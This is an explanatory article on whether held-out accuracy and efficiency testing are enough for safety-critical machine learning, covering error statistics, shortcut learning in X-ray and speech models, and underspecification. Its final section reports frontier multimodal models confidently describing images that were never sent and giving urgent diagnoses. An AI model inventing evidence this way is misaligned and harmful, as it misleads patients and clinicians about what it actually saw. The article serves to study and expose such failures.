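# Is accuracy testing enough for safety-critical machine-learning models?

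## What does accuracy testing measure, and when is a model safety-critical?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. For instance, a developer collects a hundred thousand chest X-rays that doctors have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Such models help doctors read medical scans and help driver-assistance systems detect pedestrians, and aviation regulators are working out how to certify them for aircraft. Before a model goes into use, its developers usually report how often it is right on examples that were not used to build it, how fast it runs and how much it costs to run. These measurements are enough for software that sorts holiday photographs, but machine-learning researchers, safety engineers and medical statisticians disagree about whether they are enough when a wrong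 answer can injure or kill someone.

### Training and the held-out test

In supervised learning, the most common method for such tasks, each training example pairs an input with a known answer, called a label. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes how an algorithm then trains a neural network by adjusting its millions or billions of numerical parameters, step by step, to reduce a "loss function". This is a formula that scores the model's errors on the training data. The loss rarely reaches zero. Even if it did, that would be little evidence that the model works on new inputs, because a model that large can memorise its examples.

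Developers therefore keep some of the labelled examples out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these examples that the model answers correctly. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training data.

What the figure licenses anyone to conclude is a narrower matter than it looks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities. The empirical error is the average loss on the n held-out cases:

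R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. If ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, accuracy is 1 minus the test error. The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average penalty over all the cases the same source could supply. Developers measure the test error to estimate the expected error. This requires three conditions: the held-out data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

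The last condition matters more in safety work than elsewhere. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 test cases, a standard statistical rule of thumb supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Testing on more cases can fix that problem, but the same-distribution assumption is harder to deal with. The expected error describes performance in use only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases, and no amount of old data can establish this for next year's patients. A random split of one dataset also can't expose a shortcut, which is a feature that goes with the right answer only in the data at hand, because the held-out cases contain it too.

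*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one image dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. The rankings help a researcher choose the better of two designs, but a hospital needs to know how accurate a model will be on its own patients.

### What the scores count

Accuracy also combines different kinds of error. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a screening programme are ill. One model labels everybody healthy. Another flags 585 people, of whom 90 are ill and 495 are healthy.

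| | Everybody "healthy" | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.95% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by how many ill and healthy people there are, which for the second model gives 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 95% = 94.95%. Because the illness is so rare, sensitivity has little effect on accuracy, and the useless model scores four points higher. The second model's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real, is only about 15% (90 of 585). That may be fine if an alarm leads to another blood test, but probably not if it leads straight to surgery.

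Most medical models produce a probability rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which to act. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The "everybody healthy" model gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC, although the model would then put even the clearest cancers below any sensible threshold for major surgery.

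Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. On 894 women it had an AUC of 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, so its accuracy was 79%. The model's probabilities had been too low on average, and the researchers corrected them to fit the observed frequencies better. Sensitivity at the 10% threshold then rose, but accuracy fell markedly. The researchers call a measure "improper" if it can give a model a worse score when its probabilities are more correct, and they show that accuracy is improper at nearly every threshold a doctor would want to use.

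### What efficiency adds

A model also has to run on real hardware, where efficiency covers latency (the delay before an answer), throughput (answers per second), memory, energy and money. These are separate from accuracy. In tests with *HoliBench* (2026), a benchmarking toolkit, language models of comparable accuracy on a summarising task differed by as much as twelvefold in energy use.

In a moving vehicle, latency affects safety. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of one image-recognition network on one small computer under five software frameworks. The delay ranged from 2.3 to 285 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about six centimetres in the shorter time and eight metres in the longer. Accuracy also varied by up to 4.6 percentage points, although the network was nominally the same, so an accuracy figure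 from the laboratory may not apply to the program in the product.

Engineers in the car industry have tried to test speed and accuracy together. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores a system by the time within which it completes 99.9% of its queries, because an average would hide occasional long delays. At fifteen camera frames a second, an answer slower than this can still occur about once a minute. Suppliers may compress the model to gain speed, but it must keep 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's accuracy, depending on the task. The benchmark does not test whether the reference model was accurate enough for the road.

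### When a use is safety-critical

A use is safety-critical if a wrong output can lead to injury, death or serious damage. The term applies to the use rather than the model, since the same network might tag photographs on a phone or look for people in front of a lorry. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a braking system receiving no warning of a pedestrian ahead. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk this way, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply the two, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing a hundred people carries the same risk as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing one.

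Safety engineers aim to reduce risk to a level society tolerates, not to zero. As the National Academies explain, they list the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each, and add safeguards until the risk falls below that level. The level varies a good deal. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) note in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

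The National Academies consider a 5% error rate excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of object recognition, whereas for the strictest uses, safety standards provide for critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation, and a car that films a pedestrian many times a second can tolerate missing a frame. But these differences don't explain a gap of seven or eight orders of magnitude, and the National Academies committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

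A lower error count also doesn't always mean a lower risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that the loss functions of ordinary machine learning measure an abstract distance between the predicted and true values, and don't account for loss of life. In the screening example, the "everybody healthy" model makes 100 errors, all of them missed illnesses. The second model makes 505, of which 10 are missed illnesses and 495 are false alarms. If both kinds of error did equal harm, the first model would be better. But the second has 90 fewer missed illnesses in exchange for 495 more false alarms, so it is better once a missed illness is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The 10% threshold for ADNEX implies a ratio of nine to one. At that ratio, counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the first model does 900 units of harm and the second does 585.

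The ratio has to come from doctors and patients, and their answers differ. Clinicians the ADNEX researchers consulted gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that good statistical scores are not enough to decide whether a hospital should use a model. For driving, the National Academies propose dividing the system's work into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and requiring much lower error rates in the scenarios where an error would do the most harm.

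### Operational domain and distribution shift

All of these estimates refer to some set of conditions. A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For a driver-assistance system, that might be motorways, by day, in good weather. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how European aviation regulators distinguish the operational domain of the whole system from the "operational design domain" of its machine-learning part.

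Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It breaks the same-distribution assumption and can occur inside or outside the operational domain. The National Academies name three causes. The training data may have gaps, as when a system that learned stop signs from clear pictures has to recognize them in a snowstorm. Because real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect, developers may have trained the model on simulated scenes, which may differ from real roads. Finally, the mix of cases may change.

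The last cause is easy to overlook because every individual case may be of a familiar type. A model that is right on 98% of common cases and 60% of rare ones would have a held-out accuracy of 96.1% if rare cases made up 5% of the test data. At a hospital where rare cases made up 40% of patients, the same model's accuracy would drop to 82.8%. Training encourages this gap in accuracy, since an algorithm that minimises average loss gains more from the common cases. The committee gives the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and then used for military veterans or people in rural areas.

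### What the two sides disagree about

Nobody in this debate proposes dropping accuracy testing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to look inside models, but in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* they still consider benchmarks informative. They object that evaluation tends to stop at benchmarks, and the National Academies likewise find that it usually measures only accuracy on the task. The dispute is over whether held-out accuracy, together with efficiency, is enough to justify a safety-critical use and, if not, whether the missing part is more testing of outputs or an examination of the reasoning that produces them.

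Lee and colleagues argue for looking inside a model because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. A defender of output testing can answer that if the difference matters, some input will reveal it, and testers should find that input. Much then depends both on whether people can think of the dangerous inputs in advance and on whether the tools for looking inside a model can be trusted. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many current tools fall short, because the same intervention on a model's internals may work on one input and fail on a similar one.

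An image classifier turns pixels into numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each possible label. For safety purposes, its "reasoning" means which features of the picture drive those scores and how the model combines them, rather than thoughts it could report. This reasoning determines, for example, whether the label on a picture of an animal would change if only the background were different.

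For a language model, "reasoning" can mean two things. Many language models write out intermediate steps before an answer, and people naturally call those steps the reasoning. The word can also mean the computation that produces both the steps and the answer. The steps are themselves output, and they may or may not match that computation.

Working out what a model computes is difficult even in a toy case. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine *el*, and a single internal unit that is active whenever it does so. The unit might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a male person, which would not. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit's activity fits both explanations equally well. An examiner can then distinguish them only by testing the model on sentences about female doctors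 or men who aren't doctors.

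## How can an accurate model be right for the wrong reasons?

Scans of ill people may differ from scans of healthy people in the lesion, but also in the machine that took them or the letters a technician placed beside the chest. Training strengthens a model's response to any feature that accompanies the right answer, which can include the machine or the letters. Answers based on those features can then score as correct on a held-out test from the same hospital, where the same correlations are likely to hold.

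### How training picks up a shortcut

Suppose Hospital A has images of 500 ill and 500 healthy people. It sends most of its ill patients to one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of the picture, so the mark appears on 95% of the ill images and 5% of the healthy ones. The illness also causes a faint lesion, and a model that uses only the lesion classifies 90% of each group correctly. If the errors from the two clues are unrelated, the 1,000 images divide as follows:

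| | Lesion gives the right answer | Lesion gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark gives the right answer | 855 | 95 |
| Mark gives the wrong answer | 45 | 5 |

A model that uses only the mark is right on 950 of the 1,000 images (95%), and a model that uses only the lesion is right on 900 (90%). The two clues give different answers on 140 images, and the mark is right on 95 of those.

Training begins with random parameters. For each small batch of images, the algorithm calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, then moves it slightly that way. Changes that make the output rise when the mark is present help on about 95 images in 100, while changes that make it respond to the lesion help on about 90. The lesion probably also takes longer to learn, because lesions vary in size and place whereas the mark always looks the same. The loss is calculated only from the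 model's outputs and the labels, so it doesn't measure whether a feature has anything to do with the disease.

A real network would probably use both clues, but the mark would still determine its answer. In Hospital A's data, the presence of the mark multiplies the odds of illness by 19 (95% divided by 5%), and its absence divides them by 19. The factor for the lesion is 9. A patient with a lesion but no mark therefore goes from even odds to odds of 9 to 19, a 32% probability of illness. With a threshold of 50%, the best possible combination of the two clues follows the mark whenever they disagree, even though the network has learned to detect the lesion.

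If the developers hold out 200 of these images at random, the mark will be about as common in each group as it was in training. The mark model will score around 95%, which correctly estimates its accuracy on further images from Hospital A. A larger held-out set would only make that estimate more precise. At Hospital B, half of the ill and half of the healthy images carry the mark, so the mark model gets half of each group right and scores 50%, while the lesion model still scores 90%. A developer who had chosen between them by held-out accuracy would have picked the mark model, which does no better than chance at Hospital B.

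Hospital A's own data could have exposed the problem. On the 50 images where relying on the mark leads to the wrong answer, the mark model gets none right and the lesion model gets 45 right. But someone has to suspect the mark before sorting the images by it. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay by three machine-learning researchers, describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but failed when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Shape and position fitted the training data equally well, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape rather than position, even if shape seems the obvious choice to a person.

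### Tags and borders

Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to small movements that its questioners made without noticing.

The best-known machine example also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and had excellent accuracy on categories such as "horse" and "car". The researchers then applied an attribution method, which scores how much each pixel contributed to the output. The neural network's highest scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector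 classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph.

A heatmap alone would be weak evidence, so the researchers altered the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse images greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The held-out images had the same tags, so the test accuracy did not show that the classifier relied on them.

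Only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so the classifier also used other clues. When the researchers grouped similar heatmaps by computer, they found that these included the horse and rider, and the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses. The same grouping showed that the neural network used blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others, and around aeroplanes this filling was usually plain blue. The researchers had missed this earlier, when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

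### The hospital as a clue

Chest X-rays also have tags, and a model that misreads an X-ray can harm a patient. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

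A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. The same network also scored lower on each original site alone, with 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The pooled score is higher because AUC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and many of the pairs in the pooled data consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, would give an AUC of 0.861.

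A network trained to recognise the hospital identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image.

It was still unclear whether the pneumonia model used the hospital to make its predictions or merely could have. To find out, the researchers built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Exactly 5% of the patients in every dataset had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

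| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, held-out images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's hospital gave no information about whether they had the disease, the model scored about the same on the held-out test and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, the model did better on the held-out test and worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the held-out scores are precise, and they rose by up to 0.16 without any gain elsewhere. In this experiment, a developer who chose the model with the highest held-out score would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana.

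Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't fully solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of patients with portable X-rays from the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that this was because the departments used machines from different manufacturers and the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

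The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of this problem. Developers in a hurry took X-rays of infected patients from one archive and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so every difference between the archives matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. It had 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 older images from the NIH. Their models did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers tested other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better, and results did not improve when they limited the Spanish positives to patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

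They also swapped the left-or-right markers on a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for that image about a million-fold. The reverse swap cut the odds for the positive image by a factor of about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. This was a single pair of images, so the million-fold figure can't be taken as typical, but a marker with no medical meaning should not have had such an effect on any image.

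DeGrave and colleagues found that testing at another hospital, which seems the obvious safeguard after Zech's study, can fail too. Networks can work out a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at hospitals they weren't trained on. If men make up more of the COVID-19 patients at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relies partly on sex will keep some of its accuracy. The same is true if it relies on the patient's position, which often depends on how ill the patient is. So a large drop in accuracy at a new hospital is a sign of trouble, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule out a shortcut.

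### Asthma and the risk of dying

A model can even learn a pattern that is true everywhere and still give dangerous advice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. But another program, which produced readable rules, learned from the same kind of data that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

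Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule that asthmatic patients were at lower risk therefore described the records correctly, but using it to decide admissions would have sent home patients whose survival depended on intensive care.

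A held-out test cannot catch this error, since the held-out asthmatics had also received intensive care and survived. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana noted that a model scores higher accuracy on the test set by predicting such things. An external test would probably not have caught the error either, if other hospitals treated asthmatics the same way. The project needed to know who would die if left at home, but the records showed who had died under the usual care. Caruana also said in the talk that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under that usual care.

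Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, but it had learned the same asthma pattern. It also lowered its risk estimate for patients with chest pain or chronic lung disease, possibly because these patients get care sooner. The researchers could see each effect in its own graph and delete or correct it.

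This case is weaker evidence about neural networks than people often think, because nobody looked inside the 1990s networks and found the asthma rule there. The team inferred that if the rule-based program had learned it, the more accurate networks must have too. The inference is reasonable, and logistic regression did learn the pattern. The team knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they worried that there might be similar patterns they hadn't noticed, for instance in pregnant women. No patient was harmed, and nobody learned how many deaths the more accurate networks might have prevented or caused.

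Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem in X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so images of collapsed lungs often show one. A model that detects the tube would score well at any hospital, but it would mostly find patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

### Same score, different behaviour

In the scanner example, the mark is a better predictor than the lesion on the training data, so a retrained model would probably rely on the mark again. But in the stars and moons example, position and shape predict equally well. This is an example of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave differently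 on data from other sources, and the held-out score gives no basis for choosing between them.

The team tested for this with a simple procedure:

1. Fix the training data, the network design and all the training settings.
2. Train the model several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.
3. Confirm that the resulting models have nearly the same held-out score.
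4. Run all of them on a stress test, which is a set of inputs chosen or altered to expose a particular weakness.
5. Compare how far the scores spread on the stress test with how far they spread on the held-out data.

If the models agree on the held-out data but disagree on the stress test, the disagreement must come from choices that the training data left open and that no developer made on purpose.

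In one of their medical tests, D'Amour and colleagues trained several models for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The models differed only in their random seeds. Their AUCs were close together on the standard test but varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. A clinic that bought one of these models could not have known from the model's score on the standard test whether it was among the better or worse ones for that camera.

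The team also tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. These models, too, had similar held-out scores, but their results differed when the researchers changed the timing and selection of laboratory tests in the records. Both can depend on the hospital's routine as well as the patient's kidney function.

Because of underspecification, a developer who retrains a model with the same data and settings may get the same held-out accuracy but different behaviour on a new camera, so a stress test of the original model is weak evidence about the retrained one. Underspecification is still easier to deal with than the scanner mark, because some of the equally accurate models may already behave well, and a developer who knows which stress test matters can pick one without losing any held-out accuracy. In the scanner example, choosing the lesion model lowers accuracy at Hospital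 A by five percentage points, which is hard to defend to anyone who looks only at that figure.

### Newer models and speech recordings

Most of these cases involve models that learned from labelled examples. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on huge amounts of data without labels for the task, and add a small classifier on top. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that this broad training can introduce its own shortcuts, although one might hope it would weaken those of any single dataset.

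Researchers repeated the COVID-19 exercise with PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Their classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate, averaged over infected and uninfected patients. It classified all the NIH images correctly, but it wrongly classified 40% of the uninfected patients in the mixed online collection as infected. That collection is closer to the variety of real practice. When the researchers examined why PubMedCLIP treated certain COVID-19 images as similar, they found that it was responding to writing on the X-rays.

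CLIP, a general-purpose model trained to match pictures to captions, had the same weakness. A classifier built on it identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which dropped to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to people in photographs of fish. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. These losses are moderate, and the models clearly used more than the shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. For example, text in a picture helps match it to its caption, so CLIP's training encourages the model to respond to text. Such a flaw is worse in a foundation model than in an ordinary classifier because every product built on the model may inherit it.

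The same researchers examined a simple system for finding defects in manufactured goods. It missed 4% of defective items on the original test images. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, one that removes fine-grained noise, it missed 26%. The system had relied partly on that noise, so it did worse on the cleaner images.

Speech recordings allow an unusually direct check for shortcuts, because a researcher can remove the speech. In an earlier study, a model detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran a similar check on five other datasets. They trained the same type of classifier on full recordings and on only the parts where software detected no speech, and repeated the test after filtering out background noise. The figures below are weighted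 F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real. They come from one of the three methods the researchers used to turn sound into numbers.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only | Silence, noise filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (a speech disorder) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
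| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

For TORGO and DAIC-WoZ, a classifier given only the silent parts of the recordings did as well as one given the full recordings. In TORGO, this result disappeared after noise filtering, which suggests that the rooms or microphones differed between patients and healthy speakers. The results for Parkinson's disease are more reassuring. On MDVR-KCL, silence was nearly useless with this method, and it also did clearly worse than full recordings with the other two methods when noise was not filtered. On NeuroVoz, however, those two methods gave almost equal scores for silence and full recordings.

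Jouaiti and Ma conclude that classifiers given only silence frequently matched or beat those given the full audio. Their results support this for some of the five datasets, but not all. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them involves about three people. Everyone recorded in UCLASS stutters, and the test on it shows only that a classifier can recognise the recording site. A high score from silence proves that the shortcut is available and that a good held-out score on that dataset is poor evidence of a medical skill. It does not prove that a model given the full recording relies on silence.

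### How often does it happen?

One good counterexample refutes the claim that high held-out accuracy guarantees sound reasoning, and there are now plenty. We can't use them to estimate how often accurate models rely on shortcuts, because researchers who publish on shortcuts tend to choose datasets in which they expect to find some. DeGrave and colleagues themselves describe the usual COVID-19 datasets as close to the worst possible case. Zech's team compared held-out and external scores in five natural pairings and found a significant drop in three. The other two both used the Indiana set, which is so small that a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected.

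Estimating how common shortcuts are would require testing a representative sample of models, including those nobody suspects of using them. The published literature on medical imaging doesn't allow such an estimate. In a 2024 review, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues went through 173 papers and analysed 37 in detail. They found that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

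Some evidence suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to only one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including a Spanish collection called BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish COVID-19 images from an archive of the same name and their uninfected cases from an older archive in the same region. Models trained on that combination also did well on held-out images and poorly elsewhere. Finding neither the sharpness nor the contrast shortcut in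 a dataset therefore doesn't rule out others, and the finding may no longer hold once a developer adds images from another source.

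## Do current language and image-reading models reason as their answers suggest?

The X-ray classifiers in the previous section produced a score without an explanation. Newer general-purpose models such as GPT-5, Gemini and Claude accept an image along with a question in ordinary language, and they can describe the image and argue for a diagnosis. Their explanations are useful as a check only if the model used the image and the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

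### Answering without the image

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs an image is to leave it out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about X-rays, street scenes, handwritten notes and other pictures, and sent them without the images. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, instead of pointing out that the image was missing. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. When the question was which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5's answer was kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was heart muscle, and both answers cited features of the missing image as evidence.

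The researchers call these invented pictures mirages. For each of five kinds of medical image, they asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times, falsely stating in the prompt that an image was attached. Its answers were heavily skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload, the model could therefore give an urgent diagnosis without warning that the image was missing.

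The team also ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six public benchmarks, first with the images or video frames and then without them. Without the visuals, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

Part of the accuracy that models keep without images is due to chance. Random guessing would score about 50% on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on MedXpertQA-MM with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy but only about half of its margin over chance.

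For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. Converted to percentages, the changes are as follows:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% → 43.8% | 63.5% → 44.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% → 43.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 77.8% → 37.9% |
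| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% → 47.9% | 68.0% → 49.6% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy here without the images. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks, perhaps because they come from a separate run. All three models clearly used the images, which added between 17 and 40 percentage points to their accuracy.

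### The text-only model that beat radiologists

*Mirage* trained Qwen 2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On held-out ReXVQA questions, the model scored higher than all the frontier systems in the comparison, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Qwen 2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

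This is strong evidence against the benchmark. If a model can get the top score from the wording of the questions and options alone, a high score is no evidence that a model can read X-rays. The wording is a shortcut that also works on the held-out questions.

The small model's result is much weaker evidence about the frontier models. That model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark, so it could learn patterns in how people or software had written them. The radiologists had no such training, and the result does not show that GPT-5 or Gemini relied on the same clues. Using the text isn't always a fault either, since a doctor also considers a patient's age and symptoms before looking at the scan. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images. The evidence against the frontier models themselves is that they described missing images when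 they were free to say that no image was there. In the benchmark runs, by contrast, several prompts instructed them to choose an answer.

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. On all three benchmarks in the table, GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than when the researchers left out the image without telling the model. The usual check therefore misses some of the questions it is meant to find. The researchers suspect that the model can pick up hidden patterns in the questions when it acts as if it has an image, but they did not examine its internals.

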